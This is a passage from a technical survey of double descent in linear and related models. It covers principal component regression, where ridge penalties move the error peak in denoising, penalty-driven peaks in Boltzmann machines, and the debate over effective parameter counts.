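Engineers running this kind of simulation have conventionally used as many points as modes, which is enough to make the equations solvable. Klishin and colleagues argue that this may be the worst possible choice, and some of their simulations diverged at or near it. Using fewer points than modes worked for the ocean maps, but it is not a remedy here because the simulation feeds each estimate into the next time step and the larger errors build up. The remaining remedies are a well-tuned penalty or extra points.

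## PCA fitted to the training inputs: the peak disappears

Most people who use PCA before a regression compute the components from the training inputs. Test error then has no peak at n = k, where the fixed reductions of the previous section put it, and none at n = d, as long as k is well below d.

### Why fitted components behave differently

Small singular values cause the blow-up in least squares. A fixed reduction to k dimensions produces a new table that has a small singular value when n is close to k, whereas PCA on the training inputs keeps only the k largest singular values of the original table X.

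The running example has 200 coordinates of equal variance, a signal of 1 and σ² = 0.25. With 50 samples, keeping 50 fixed coordinates gives a table whose smallest singular value is usually below 0.2, while the 50 principal components of the same samples have singular values of about 7 or more. With 200 samples, the smallest singular value of X is usually below 0.1, but the 50 leading components all have singular values above about 18.

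With PCA, the signal in the discarded components is still lost, but the fit does not amplify it. After a fixed reduction, the discarded signal acts as noise that the fit amplifies near n = k, because the discarded coordinates happen to correlate with the kept ones in the training sample. The principal components of the training inputs are exactly uncorrelated in that sample, so the weight on one component is the same whether or not the fit includes the others.

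For inputs of equal variance, the excess risk of PCR is on average

(1 − k/d) · ‖β‖² + σ² · (1/s₁² + … + 1/s_k²)

where s₁, …, s_k are the k largest singular values of X. Huang and colleagues compare PCR with a random projection to k dimensions. For k below n, its limiting risk is the previous section's formula rearranged:

(1 − k/d) · ‖β‖² · n/(n − k) + σ² · k/(n − k)

Both terms of the second formula diverge as n approaches k. In the first, nothing special happens there.

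*The High-Dimensional Asymptotics of Principal Component Regression* (Green and Romanov, 2024) derives the exact limiting risk of PCR when n, d and k grow in proportion. The PCA columns below use its limiting formula for inputs that vary equally in every direction, so the values are approximate.

| Samples n | No reduction | Fixed reduction, k = 50 | PCA on training inputs, k = 50 | PCA on training inputs, best k |
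|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.83 | infinite | 0.83 | 0.83 (k = 50) |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.77 | 0.79 | 0.71 (k = 86) |
| 200 | infinite | 1.09 | 0.78 | 0.52 (k = 137) |
| 400 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.25 (k = 195) |

With 50 components, the test error falls slightly as samples are added and has no peak. At n = 50 the model fits the training labels exactly, so it is at the interpolation threshold, but its test error is not unusually high, at 0.83.

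PCA removes the peak, but the resulting model is still poor. At n = 400, its error is three times that of plain least squares, because the inputs have no low-dimensional structure and the 50 directions PCA keeps, out of 200 equally important ones, hold only a quarter of the signal.

Green and Romanov prove that when the true weights are random and of the same typical size in every direction, PCR with the best k keeps exactly the components with s² above dσ²/‖β‖², which is 50 here. This is the same cutoff above which fitting a direction helps in the earlier analysis of ridge regression. Tuned ridge still does better on these inputs, with an excess risk of about 0.39 at n = 200 against 0.52 for PCR with the best k, because it shrinks the doubtful directions instead of keeping or dropping them whole.

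### A bound on the variance

Huang and colleagues prove a bound for normal inputs of any covariance. Let λ₁ be the variance of the inputs along their strongest direction, λ_k the variance along the kth strongest, and r₀ the effective rank, the total variance divided by λ₁. With probability above 1 − e^(−t), the part of the test error that comes from label noise is at most

(σ²/n) · kλ₁/(λ_k − M)

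where M = cλ₁ · max(√(r₀/n), r₀/n, √(t/n)) and c is a constant. The bound requires M to be smaller than λ_k. It follows in three steps:

1. M limits how far the variances in the training sample can be from the true ones, so the kth largest sample variance is at least λ_k − M.
2. Along each kept component, label noise adds an error of σ²/n times the variance of new inputs along it, divided by its sample variance. The division is therefore by at least λ_k − M.
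3. The variances of new inputs along the k kept components add up to at most kλ₁.

If 50 kept directions have variance 1, M is 0.5, n is 1,000 and σ² is 0.25, the bound is 0.025. That is about twice the error of a regression on exactly those 50 directions.

The bound does not depend on the number of coordinates d, so it does not peak as d passes n. For the bound to be useful, the effective rank must be small relative to n, which makes M small, and λ_k must stay well above zero. The lost signal is then at most ‖β‖²(M + λ_{k+1}), which is small if the variance drops sharply after the kth direction.

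The theorem's constant c is unspecified, and Huang and colleagues note that the bound can be loose when the variances decay quickly. The theorem also does not apply near n = k. The k strongest directions each have variance at least λ_k, so k cannot exceed r₀λ₁/λ_k. Since the theorem also requires λ_k to exceed M, k must be below √(r₀n)/c, which is far below n when the effective rank is small. The theorem does rule out the old peak at n = d, but a fixed reduction to so few dimensions would have no peak there either. The evidence that there is no peak at n = k comes from the singular values, the exact limits and the experiments.

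### Experiments with 32 strong directions

Huang and colleagues generated a random covariance matrix and multiplied its 32 largest variances by 100. They compared four methods on simulated data: plain least squares, ridge with a cross-validated penalty, PCR with k = 32, and a generative model that explains inputs and labels by a few shared hidden variables. They averaged the test error over 16 trials with 256 test samples each.

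One experiment fixed n at 64 and varied d. Least squares had a peak in test error near d = 64, and the other methods had none. Above d = 64, all the methods had the same error, which fell steadily as d grew, so least squares did as well as PCR without requiring a choice of k. A likely reason is the effect described earlier, in which many weak input directions act like a ridge penalty on the strong ones.

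In the other experiment they fixed d at 128 and varied n. The error of least squares peaked near n = 128, so adding samples made it worse as n approached that value. The errors of the other three methods were nearly the same and fell steadily. These conditions favoured PCR, because k matched the true number of strong directions.

Another test of the mechanism creates a weak direction on purpose. An attacker adds one training example whose input lies almost, but not exactly, in the span of the existing inputs. This adds a tiny singular value, and when d exceeds n, the attacker can make the error of plain least squares as large as they like. In the simulation with 64 samples, the attack greatly increased the error of least squares for d above 64 but had little effect on PCR or ridge. The attack was designed against least squares, so PCR may still be vulnerable to other attacks. PCR also loses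 its protection if k is large enough to keep the weak directions.

### Five ways to project

Huang and colleagues also compared projection methods with n = 50 and d = 75, varying the projection dimension k. PCR and partial least squares, which favours directions that vary together with the label, compute the projection from the training data. The other three methods don't: PCR on the components of the true covariance, random projection with normal weights, and random projection onto perpendicular directions. Huang and colleagues also ran the last method with a tuned ridge penalty.

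The input covariance had one of four shapes: equal variance in every direction, a sharp drop in variance after the 16th direction, exponential decay, or polynomial decay. The true weights were random, with the same typical size in every direction, and the signal-to-noise ratio was 16.

PCR on the training inputs beat the unregularised fixed projections, most clearly when the variances decayed. It beat PCR on the true covariance at almost every k, even though that method used information no practitioner has. Beyond k = n, the error of the fixed projections fell again, as in Xu and Hsu's curve. But Huang and colleagues found that PCR on the true covariance did no better there than the plain minimum-norm fit. Only the perpendicular projection with ridge reached about the same minimum as PCR on the training inputs.

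Knowing the true components can hurt because they are uncorrelated over the whole population but not within a sample of 50. The regression is fitted to the sample, where the true components overlap and leave weak directions. Huang and colleagues point out that the projected table always has singular values no larger than the corresponding ones of X, which favours PCR on the training inputs. But the components that PCA finds in the sample may be tilted away from the true ones. They therefore claim only that PCR on the training inputs is much better conditioned near k = n, not that it always has the lower variance.

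With a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, every method did worse. Partial least squares got much worse at large k for the equal-variance and sharp-drop shapes, presumably because noise in the labels affects which directions it chooses. The shape of the PCR curves hardly changed. Averages over ten trials on simulated normal data are modest evidence for a general ranking of the methods, but the differences near k = n match what we would expect from the singular values.

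PCA fitted to a separate unlabelled sample counts as a fixed reduction. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) shows in theory and simulation that the peak returns in this case. PCA therefore removes the peak only if it is fitted to the same inputs as the regression.

### A few strong directions in a noisy background

The bound above requires a small effective rank. *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression* (Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön, 2024) uses the spiked covariance model, which can violate this condition. The inputs have variance 1 in nearly every direction and a larger variance in a few directions, called spikes. Each input is a noisy linear mixture of a few hidden variables, which also determine the label, so the signal is associated with the spikes. The total variance outside the spikes grows with d, and so does the effective rank if the spikes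 stay the same size.

When n and d are large, PCA can find a spike only if its variance λ exceeds 1 + √(d/n), which is 2 when n = d. Otherwise the spike doesn't produce a separate large sample variance, and its component can't be distinguished from the background ones. By the formula in Green and Romanov, when n = d, the squared overlap between the spike's component and the true direction is 0.5 for a spike of variance 3 and 0.9 for a spike of variance 11.

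Gedon and colleagues derived the limiting risk as a sum of squared bias, variance and label noise. The variance has one part for the spikes and another for the background components. If k is at most the number of spikes, the background part is exactly zero. The spike part is a sum over a fixed number of directions divided by n, so it vanishes as n grows, including at d = n. If k is larger, the background part excludes components whose sample variances fall below a cutoff.

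Gedon and colleagues simulated ten spikes with ratios d/n from 0.1 to 10, and compared the full regression with PCR that kept k = 8, 10, 50 or all but 40 of the components. They conclude that PCR regularises the model and prevents the interpolation peak. They advise against a high k, which raises the variance, but found that the exact choice among suitable values of k had little effect when d/n was between 0.5 and 2. The pattern was the same when the variances along the spikes differed between the training and test inputs, and the error was lower when the two sets of variances were more strongly correlated. Their results are limited to linear relationships and large samples.

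When d is much larger than n, PCR can even keep all n components without a blow-up. Hucker and Wahl (2022), in *A note on the prediction error of principal component regression*, explain why. Their analysis depends on the effective rank of the discarded directions, which is their total variance divided by the largest variance among them. If this number and k are both at most a small constant times n, the excess risk of PCR is at most a constant times

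λ_{k+1}‖β‖² + σ²k/n

Hucker and Wahl prove the same bound for PCR on the true components, so in this range it hardly matters which components one uses.

If the effective rank of the discarded directions is much larger than n, the sample variances are biased upwards, because the weak directions together add roughly the same amount to each. This is the ridge-like effect described earlier. In the bound for a spiked model with d well above n, each component up to the number of spikes adds about σ²/n to the variance, and each later one adds about σ²/d. With n = 100 and d = 10,000, each later component adds a hundredth as much as a spike. The variance therefore stays bounded up to k = n.

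### Keeping every component restores the peak

Lind and Yu show in *Understanding double descent through the lens of principal component regression* that PCR with all components is the same as the minimum-norm fit. The components cover every direction in which the training inputs vary, so keeping them all only rotates the inputs. The peak therefore returns in full, and Green and Romanov's formula for this case has infinite variance where n equals the rank of the inputs.

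The peak also returns gradually as k approaches the full number of components. For the equal-variance example at n = d = 200, their limiting formula gives these values:

| Components kept | Excess risk |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.78 |
| 137 (best) | 0.52 |
| 180 | 0.99 |
| 190 | 1.95 |
| 200 | infinite |

Dropping the ten lowest-variance directions makes an infinite test error finite, though still large. Green and Romanov's plots of error against d/n show the same pattern. When PCR kept a large fixed share of the components, the curve still showed double descent, while keeping a smaller share reduced or eliminated the peak.

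This matters for people who choose k by the share of variance they want to retain. In the example, retaining 99 per cent of the training variance takes about 154 components and gives an excess risk of about 0.55, close to the best possible. Retaining 99.9 per cent takes about 179 components, and the added directions, which hold only 0.9 per cent of the variance, raise the risk to about 0.93.

### When the signal lies in weak directions

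PCA does not use the labels, so it can discard a coordinate that predicts them. Suppose an input has two independent coordinates, one with variance 100 that is unrelated to the label and one with variance 1 that determines it. With k = 1 and a reasonable number of samples, PCR keeps the first coordinate and loses almost all of the signal, and more data does not help.

Statisticians have long disagreed about how often this happens. Green and Romanov recount that early authors recommended dropping the low-variance components, with Mosteller and Tukey remarking that "nature can be tricky, but not downright mean". Jolliffe later objected and gave real counterexamples. Green and Romanov take a middle position, because even when the signal lies entirely in the strongest true direction, the best k depends on the noise and on the ratio d/n, and can be one component, all of them, or some number in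 between.

This happens because PCA estimates the strong direction imperfectly, so some of it ends up in the background components. Each background component barely overlaps with the strong direction, but a large group of them together overlaps noticeably. Green and Romanov therefore warn against the common practice of plotting the sample variances and discarding the components after the visible drop. The practice works well in another of their models, where 20 hidden variables drive both the inputs and the labels. With 400 samples and enough input coordinates, keeping exactly 20 components worked best, and PCR did better than tuned ridge.

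In their time-series example, how well PCR does depends on where the signal lies. Each input is a stretch of a series whose neighbouring values are correlated, and the label depends equally on every time step. If the correlation is positive, the signal lies along the direction in which the inputs vary most. The error of tuned PCR then falls as the correlation strengthens, and PCR does better than tuned ridge when the correlation is strong. If the correlation is negative, the signal lies along the direction in which the inputs vary least, and tuned ridge does somewhat better than PCR.

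Huang and colleagues tested the unfavourable case by giving the largest true weights to the weakest directions. The results changed most for the covariance with a sharp drop after 16 directions, where PCR now had its lowest error at k = n. PCR is the minimum-norm fit at that point, so using fewer components increased the error. Partial least squares reached its best error with fewer components because it uses the labels to choose them.

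Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Principal Component Regression*, propose a way to recover some of the lost signal. They split the training data in half and fit PCR to one half. On the other half they fit weights on all the original coordinates, with a ridge-type penalty that pulls the weights towards the PCR solution instead of towards zero. They then swap the halves, repeat, and average the two results. The split is necessary because PCR might otherwise fit the training labels exactly, leaving no error for the second step to correct.

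For d larger than n, Wu and colleagues derive the exact limiting risk and find that their method beats ordinary PCR when the weak directions hold a non-negligible part of the signal. It also beats ridge when most of the signal is in the strong directions. The penalty controls the small singular values, so the method does not depend on a hard cutoff to avoid the peak.

### When no choice of k is good enough

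PCR can fail even when all the signal is in the strong directions. The upward bias in the sample variances protects against the blow-up, but it also shrinks the weights on the strong directions. The weak directions add roughly their total variance divided by n to every sample variance, an amount that Peng Zhao (2026) calls the floor in *De-floored Principal Component Regression*. If the floor is a, and a strong direction would have sample variance s without it, PCR recovers only the fraction s/(s + a) of that direction's weight.

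Suppose there are 100 samples, one strong direction of variance 1 that carries the whole signal, and 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.01. The weak directions have a total variance of 100, so the floor is 1. PCR with one component recovers about half of the true weight, which leaves about a quarter of the signal as error even without label noise. Keeping more components does not fix this, because the floor is part of every sample variance. Zhao proves a lower bound on the error in such cases that holds for any number of components k.

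The proposed correction estimates the floor as the average of the discarded sample variances and subtracts it from the kept ones before dividing. In the example, this restores the weight, and it adds little error because new inputs barely vary along the weak directions. Zhao proves that, under suitable conditions, the error of the corrected method becomes negligible relative to that of PCR with the best k.

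Subtracting the floor can also mean dividing by a number close to zero again, because if k is too large, some of the kept sample variances are barely above the floor. Zhao therefore allows only values of k that leave a margin. In the simulations, each corrected variance had to be at least a tenth of the original. The correction works best when d is far larger than n. When the two are comparable, the weak directions add very different amounts to different components, so subtracting a single average is generally not the best correction.

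## Data that vary mainly along one direction: peaks away from the interpolation threshold

In the linear regressions so far, the peak occurred where the number of samples n equalled some number of dimensions, such as the number of coordinates d, the rank r or the number k kept by a fixed reduction. Ridge regularisation lowered the peak, and at its optimal strength removed it. In a denoising problem, ridge can also move the peak to a sample size several times d, far from the interpolation threshold.

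### Denoising a signal on a line

A denoiser takes a noisy input and predicts the clean version. Suppose every clean input lies on one line through the origin of the d-dimensional input space, so the clean data have rank 1. Adding independent noise to all d coordinates gives the noisy inputs rank d. Since the targets are the clean inputs, a linear denoiser only has to predict a point's position on the line from its d noisy coordinates. This is a regression with d weights, noisy inputs and exact labels.

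*Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (Kausik, Srivastava and Sonthalia, 2023) analyses this problem without ridge, for clean data of any fixed low rank. The main part of the test error comes from new noise passing through the weights. It contains the factor 1/(1 − d/n) when n is above d, and 1/(1 − n/d) when n is below d. Both factors diverge as n approaches d, so the peak is at n = d whatever the rank of the clean data. This agrees with the earlier finding that the peak follows the rank of the inputs given to the model, which is d here because of the noise.

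The formulas were tested on CIFAR photographs reduced to their first 25, 50, 100 or 150 principal components, with noise then added. The predicted errors were within 1 per cent of the measured ones on average, even for test images from other collections. PCA does not remove the peak here because the noise added afterwards makes the data vary in every direction again.

### Ridge strength sets the position of the peak

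Sonthalia, Li and Gu (2023), in *Under-Parameterized Double Descent for Ridge Regularized Least Squares Denoising of Data*, added a ridge penalty of μ² times the sum of squared weights, for a signal on a line. The average squared position on the line is 1, and the noise has variance 1/d in each coordinate. For large d, their formula simplifies to

test error ≈ (1/d) · ½ · [1 + (n/d + μ² + 1) / √((n/d + μ² − 1)² + 4μ²)]

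Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero puts the peak at n = d(1 + μ²). Using the full formula, Sonthalia and colleagues proved that a peak exists at some n above d for large d and suitable values of μ, and conjectured that it lies near d(1 + μ²). Their simulations with d = 1,000 and μ = 0.1, 1 and 2 agreed with the conjecture.

The table gives the large-d values as multiples of 1/d, which is the error of simply projecting each noisy input onto the true line.

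| Samples per coordinate, n/d | No ridge | μ = 0.1 | μ = 1 | μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.93 | 1.11 | 1.02 |
| 1 | infinite | 5.52 | 1.17 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.21 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.06 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.05 |

As the penalty μ increases, the peak moves from n = 1.01d at μ = 0.1 to 2d at μ = 1 and 5d at μ = 2, but it also shrinks. At μ = 2 it is almost negligible, only 6 per cent above the error of the projection.

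Ridge also shrinks the signal, which adds an error that the simplified formula leaves out. With d = 1,000 and μ = 2, this error raises the value at n = 500 from 1.02 to about 1.11. The curve then falls, rises slightly to its peak at n = 5,000 and falls again. So the shape of the curve depends on d, although the peak stayed at the same ratio n/d when d doubled in simulations by Sonthalia and colleagues.

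### Why the peak moves

To reproduce the signal, the weights need a component of about 1 along the line. The fit builds this from the principal directions of the training noise, giving each direction a factor proportional to 1/(s² + μ²), where s is the singular value of the noise in that direction. The error is smallest when all these factors are equal and grows as they become more uneven.

With very few samples, most directions have s = 0 and get the same weight. With very many samples, the training noise is about equally strong in every direction, so the weights are again nearly equal. In between, the fit gives more weight to directions in which the training noise happened to be weak, but the noise in new inputs is just as strong in those directions as in the others.

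The values of s² have mean n/d and variance n/d across directions. We can measure how uneven the weights are by dividing their variance by their squared mean. When μ² is large, this ratio is about (n/d)/(n/d + μ²)², which is largest at n/d = μ², close to the exact answer of 1 + μ². New samples at first make the directions more different from one another, but later the growing average outweighs those differences. With a larger penalty, this change takes more samples.

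For ordinary regression, by contrast, Sonthalia and colleagues describe earlier results in which changing the ridge strength alters the peak's height but not its position. In the later version of their paper, they attribute the position to the singular values of the inputs and the alignment between the targets and the inputs' principal directions. Ordinary label noise has no preferred direction and adds nothing to the weights where s is zero. In the denoising problem, the targets align with the strongest direction of the inputs, and the resulting weights are largest where s is zero.

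### Samples that all lie on one line

The later version also has an example without ridge. A share π₁ of the samples vary equally in every direction, the rest lie on a single line, and the labels have noise variance 1. When π₁n is above d, the limiting excess risk is

π₁ · d/(π₁n − d)

The peak is at π₁n = d, or n = 2d if half of the samples lie on the line. The formula is the ordinary one for π₁n samples, multiplied by the chance that a new input is not on the line. As in the earlier examples of pooled data, samples barely help the model learn directions in which they do not vary. The model cannot fit the noisy labels on the line exactly, so training error is well above zero at the peak.

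Ullah and Welsh (2024), in *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models*, also report double descent when there are more samples than coordinates. They find it after adding irrelevant samples, and attribute it to the shrinkage these samples cause.

### Over samples or over parameters

The curves above hold d constant and vary n. When Sonthalia and colleagues held n at 1,000 and varied d, they found a peak at μ = 0.1 but none at μ = 0.2. In their set-up the total noise per input stays at 1, so the noise along the line shrinks as d grows. The error therefore falls unless the weights become uneven fast enough to offset this. By the formula, increasing d from 500 to 1,000 raises the error from 0.0039 to 0.0055 at μ = 0.1, but lowers it from 0.0037 to 0.0030 at μ = 0.2.

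At the larger values of μ, the sum of squared weights still peaked but the test error did not. This counts against using the size of the weights alone to locate a peak in test error, an approach that the explanation by Belkin and colleagues might suggest.

Sonthalia and colleagues also tuned the signal strength in the training data for a given μ, but the peak over samples remained. When they tuned μ as well, the error fell steadily.

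### Fewer dimensions can move this peak or create it

Suppose a fixed reduction keeps k of the d dimensions of the noisy inputs, including the direction of the line. The noise in each kept dimension still has variance 1/d, and the same algebra gives a peak at n = k + μ²d. With d = 1,000 and k = 50, the peak moves from 2,000 samples to 1,050 when μ = 1, and its height above the projection error drops from 21 per cent to about 1 per cent. When μ = 0.1, the peak moves from 1,010 samples to 60. It moves by d − k samples in both cases, but the relative change is much smaller when the penalty is strong.

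Reducing the dimension of the clean data before adding noise can produce a visible peak instead of removing one. Sonthalia and colleagues projected MNIST digits onto a few dimensions, added noise and fitted the ridge denoiser. With 10 dimensions and μ = 0.1, and with 5 dimensions and μ = 1, the test error had a peak near d/n = 1/(1 + μ²). With all 784 dimensions and μ = 1, it had none. This is probably because full images vary a little in many directions, and ridge and noise largely suppress that variation. The error from this lost signal falls steadily as samples are added, and could hide a peak that is only about 20 per cent high.

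Sonthalia and colleagues also trained a neural network with one hidden layer of 784 units to denoise digits projected onto a random 10-dimensional subspace. Its test error peaked four times as the number of samples varied, all in what they call the underparameterised range. Unlike the peak in the linear model, these peaks did not seem to move with the ridge strength, and they coincided with dips in training error. The researchers therefore think the cause is probably different.

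### Boltzmann machines and the strength of weight decay

A peak can also appear when the horizontal axis is the strength of the penalty. Tulinski, Cocco and colleagues (2026), in *Spherical Boltzmann machines*, study a generative model that gives each input x a probability proportional to exp(½xᵀWx), where W is a table of trained weights. The inputs all have the same length, so they lie on a sphere, which makes the model solvable when d is large. In the paper, K is the number of training samples (n here) and γ is the strength of weight decay, a ridge penalty on W.

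The error is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average log ratio of an input's probability under the model to its true probability, taken over inputs the model generates. It is zero for a perfect model and large for a model that often generates inputs with low true probability.

In the solved case, the true distribution favours one direction and the model trains on two samples. When γ is small, the generated inputs line up with that direction. More weight decay weakens this alignment, which disappears at γ = c₁. Here c₁ is the share of each sample's squared length that lies along the strongest direction of the data, added up over the samples. The error spikes at this point and then falls, and its value per coordinate is

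(error per coordinate of a model with zero weights) + 1/(4γη)

The second term comes from random variation in the weights. Tulinski and colleagues assume that training ends at a random draw from a range of plausible weights. The draws cluster more tightly around the best fit when η is larger. If training always ended at the best fit, the second term would be zero and the second descent would be a flat line.

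The second descent therefore leads to a model that has learned nothing. Tulinski and colleagues computed the exact error of the single best fit for a binary Boltzmann machine with 12 variables and one training sample. It was 0.28 at the best γ, compared with 8.93 for zero weights. For randomly drawn weights with η between 0.2 and 1, the error rose above 8.93 and then fell back towards it.

### The binary network test

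Tulinski and colleagues then tested a different model, a sigmoid belief network, which generates binary variables one at a time with probabilities that depend on the earlier ones. They trained it with d = 16 variables on n = 4, 8, 16 or 32 samples. The samples came either from a distribution in which all variables tend to follow one hidden pattern, or from a 4 by 4 grid in which neighbours tend to agree. In both cases, the variance along the data's main direction was about ten times that along the next direction at n = 4, and 19 to 27 times at n = 32.

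The error, averaged over 30 sampled sets of weights and ten repetitions, had a bump at every sample size. The height of the bump changed little, but its position moved from γ ≈ 0.30 with up to 8 samples to γ ≈ 1 with 16 or more. This is probably because c₁ is a sum over samples, so it grows in proportion to n. More samples pull the weights harder towards the dominant direction, so it takes more weight decay to overcome that pull.

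The peak shifted in the direction the theory predicts, but by much less. Going from 4 to 32 samples multiplies c₁ by about eight and ηc₁², the threshold that Tulinski and colleagues compare with the peak, by about 64. The peak moved by a factor of about three.

The direction in which the peak moves as data are added also depends on the units of weight decay. The optimiser in this experiment used a weight decay of dγ/(2n), relative to the average loss per sample. In those units, the peak moved towards weaker decay, from about 0.6 with 4 samples to 0.25 with 32.

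This may explain an apparent conflict with another of their experiments, which modeled daily returns for 49 industries. In that experiment, the bump moved from γ ≈ 0.1 with 1,000 training days to γ ≈ 0.03 with 11,428. However, that bump appeared when weight decay removed the weaker patterns and left the dominant one, whereas in the solved model the dominant pattern disappears.

### Two different mechanisms

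In both the denoiser and the Boltzmann machine, the peak depends on the size of a penalty relative to a quantity that grows with the number of samples. This quantity is the strength of the training noise in the denoiser and the strength of the signal in the Boltzmann machine. The denoiser has a peak as the number of samples varies, even with a single best fit. Its error is U-shaped, with no peak, when the ridge strength varies and the number of samples is fixed. The Boltzmann machine has a peak as the penalty varies, and the descent after the peak requires random variation in the weights.

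The two theories also make different assumptions. The denoising theory assumes a linear model, clean data of exactly low rank and noise of equal strength in every direction. The Boltzmann theory assumes effectively low-dimensional data and inputs on a sphere, and Tulinski and colleagues note that an ordinary multivariate Gaussian model would not show the effect. Their derivation uses non-rigorous methods from statistical physics, and they checked the results by simulation.

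Tulinski and colleagues did not vary the input dimension d in the binary network test. In their theory, the position of the spike depends on c₁, not on d itself. Removing weak directions and rescaling the inputs to the sphere would increase the share of each sample that lies along the dominant direction, which would move the spike to a larger γ. If that share is already 90 per cent, the spike's γ can increase by at most about 11 per cent.

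## Effective parameters and the dispute over whether the peak is an artefact

Curth and colleagues argue that double descent in trees, boosting and linear regression does not contradict the classical U-shaped curve. In their account, the parameter count on the horizontal axis combines two kinds of complexity, and the experimenter increases the first to its limit before increasing the second. Test error follows a classical curve as each kind increases, and the peak is where the two curves join. They tested this by rerunning the experiments of Belkin and colleagues, mainly with 10,000 MNIST images.

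### Trees and boosting

In the tree experiment, Belkin and colleagues added leaves to a single tree until it was fully grown, then added more trees. Curth and colleagues varied the number of leaves and the number of trees separately. When they added leaves to a fixed number of trees, test error either fell and then rose, or fell and levelled off. When they added trees with a fixed number of leaves, test error fell and levelled off.

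The 2019 double descent curve for trees first shows test error as a single tree gains leaves, then as more trees are added. When Curth and colleagues started adding trees at 50, 100 or 200 leaves instead of 500, the peak moved or disappeared. Models that never fit their training data exactly could also have a second descent.

Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. Belkin and colleagues added trees in this way until the training error was close to zero, then averaged several independently boosted models. Varying the number of trees per model and the number of models separately again gave classical curves.

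For both methods, the peak's position depends on when the experimenter changes what they are adding, so it is fair to call the peak an artefact. Someone who added only leaves, or only trees, would not see a second descent.

### Linear regression

Linear regression is a harder case for this argument because the experimenter only adds features. Belkin and colleagues used H random Fourier features, which are waves with random directions and frequencies, evaluated at each image. When H is larger than n, the minimum-norm fit is the same as PCR with all n components, so it has n fitted weights however large H becomes. Curth and colleagues therefore split the H features into k fitted components and H − k excess features. Each new feature adds a fitted component until H = n, and an excess feature after that.

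Adding features beyond the number of samples n changes which n components PCA finds and makes them better suited to regression. Suppose there are 100 samples and the features are independent with variance 1. With 100 features, the singular values of the training table range from almost zero to about 20. With 400 features they range from about 10 to 30, and with 10,000 from about 90 to 110. The fit has 100 weights in each case, but the larger feature sets don't produce the weak directions that amplify noise. In Curth and colleagues' experiment, extra raw features also substantially raised the singular values of the weaker components.

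They then varied the two numbers separately. With the number of excess features fixed, test error followed a U-shaped curve as k grew. With k fixed, it fell as they added excess features. They could move or remove the peak by fixing k at 2,500, 5,000 or 7,500 and adding only excess features from there. By alternating between increasing k and adding excess features, they produced several peaks, some at more than n raw features.

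This split helps explain why fixed and fitted reductions behave differently. In the earlier example with 100 samples and 200 coordinates, the minimum-norm fit has 100 fitted components and 100 excess features, and its excess risk is 0.75. Dropping 50 coordinates at random leaves 100 fitted components but only 50 excess features, which moves the model closer to the peak and raises the excess risk to 1.52. PCA on the training inputs with k = 50 leaves 50 fitted components and 150 excess features, which moves the model away from the peak, and the excess risk is 0.79.

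Calling the peak an artefact is less convincing here than for trees. The change at H = n results from minimum-norm least squares, not from a choice by the experimenter, so anyone who keeps adding features to such a model will see the peak there. However, the experiments show that adding parameters in other ways puts the peak elsewhere.

### Counting effective parameters

Curth and colleagues then looked for a single measure of complexity that would work for all three methods. Each method predicts by taking a weighted sum of the training labels:

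prediction at x = s₁(x)·y₁ + … + s_n(x)·y_n

A tree, for example, gives equal weight to every label in the leaf that x falls into and no weight to the others. If the weights are fixed and the labels have independent noise of variance σ², the variance of the prediction is σ² times the sum of the squared weights. Statisticians have long added up these sums over the training inputs to get an effective number of parameters, which equals P for ordinary least squares with P below n. Curth and colleagues extended the definition to any set of m inputs x₁, …, x_m:

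effective parameters = (n/m) × [sum over the m inputs of s₁(x_j)² + … + s_n(x_j)²]

A method that averages five labels gives each a weight of 1/5. The squares of these weights add up to 1/5, so the method has n/5 effective parameters. Copying a single label gives n effective parameters, and averaging all the labels gives 1. Least squares can use large positive and negative weights, so it can have far more than n effective parameters.

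When the inputs vary equally in every direction, the average effective parameter count at new inputs is nd/(n − d − 1) for d below n − 1, and n²/(d − n − 1) for d above n + 1. The table uses the earlier example with n = 200, a signal of 1 and σ² = 0.25.

| Coordinates d | Effective parameters, training inputs | Effective parameters, new inputs | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 202 | 0.25 |
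| 190 | 190 | 4,222 | 5.28 |
| 210 | 200 | 4,444 | 5.60 |
| 400 | 200 | 201 | 0.75 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 22 | 0.93 |

Once the model interpolates, its effective parameter count at the training inputs stays at 200, because each prediction equals its training label. At new inputs, the count rises and falls with the test error around the peak, and a model with 2,000 coordinates has fewer effective parameters than one with 100.

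If we plot test error against the effective parameter count at new inputs, the curve turns back to the left beyond the threshold, because the count falls as models grow. In the MNIST experiments, Curth and colleagues found that the points that had formed the second descent now lay on U-shaped curves, one for each number of trees or excess features.

However, the effective count alone does not determine the error. In the table, the models with 100 and 400 coordinates have almost the same effective count, but their excess risks are 0.25 and 0.75, because the larger model misses half of the signal. In the MNIST experiments, by contrast, the error curves for more trees or more excess features were lower.

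For linear regression, one can use the effective parameter count to predict where the peak will be before seeing any labels, because the weights s depend only on the inputs. For trees and boosting, the weights also depend on the training labels, so one has to train the model first, but computing the count still doesn't require test labels. Curth and colleagues suggest using the count to choose among models that all fit the training data exactly. They tried this with boosting, but describe the evidence as anecdotal.

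The 2023 work did not cover deep networks and left open whether these also combine two kinds of complexity. Jeffares and van der Schaar, who wrote it with a third researcher, argue in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* that double descent is rarely a practical problem but is still worth studying as a test of broader theories of how networks learn.

### Complexity of the model or of the fitted function

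The reply came from Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*. They object that the effective count is too close to the test error itself. They prove that if the labels are pure noise of variance σ², the expected test error is

σ² × (1 + effective parameters/n)

Test error plotted against the effective count is then a rising straight line, so a second descent is impossible by construction. The objection is strong for the right arm of the U, where most of the error is variance. In the table above, the noise part of the excess risk is exactly 0.25 times the effective count divided by 200. The objection does not apply to the left arm, because real labels also contain signal that a simple model can fail to fit.

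Allerbo and Schön distinguish the complexity of a model, which is the range of functions it can produce, from the complexity of the one function that training selects. A heavily regularised flexible model can produce a simple function. The effective count describes the fitted function, while their own measure, feature-similarity complexity, describes the model:

complexity = 1 − average of cos²(angle between the feature vectors of two random inputs)

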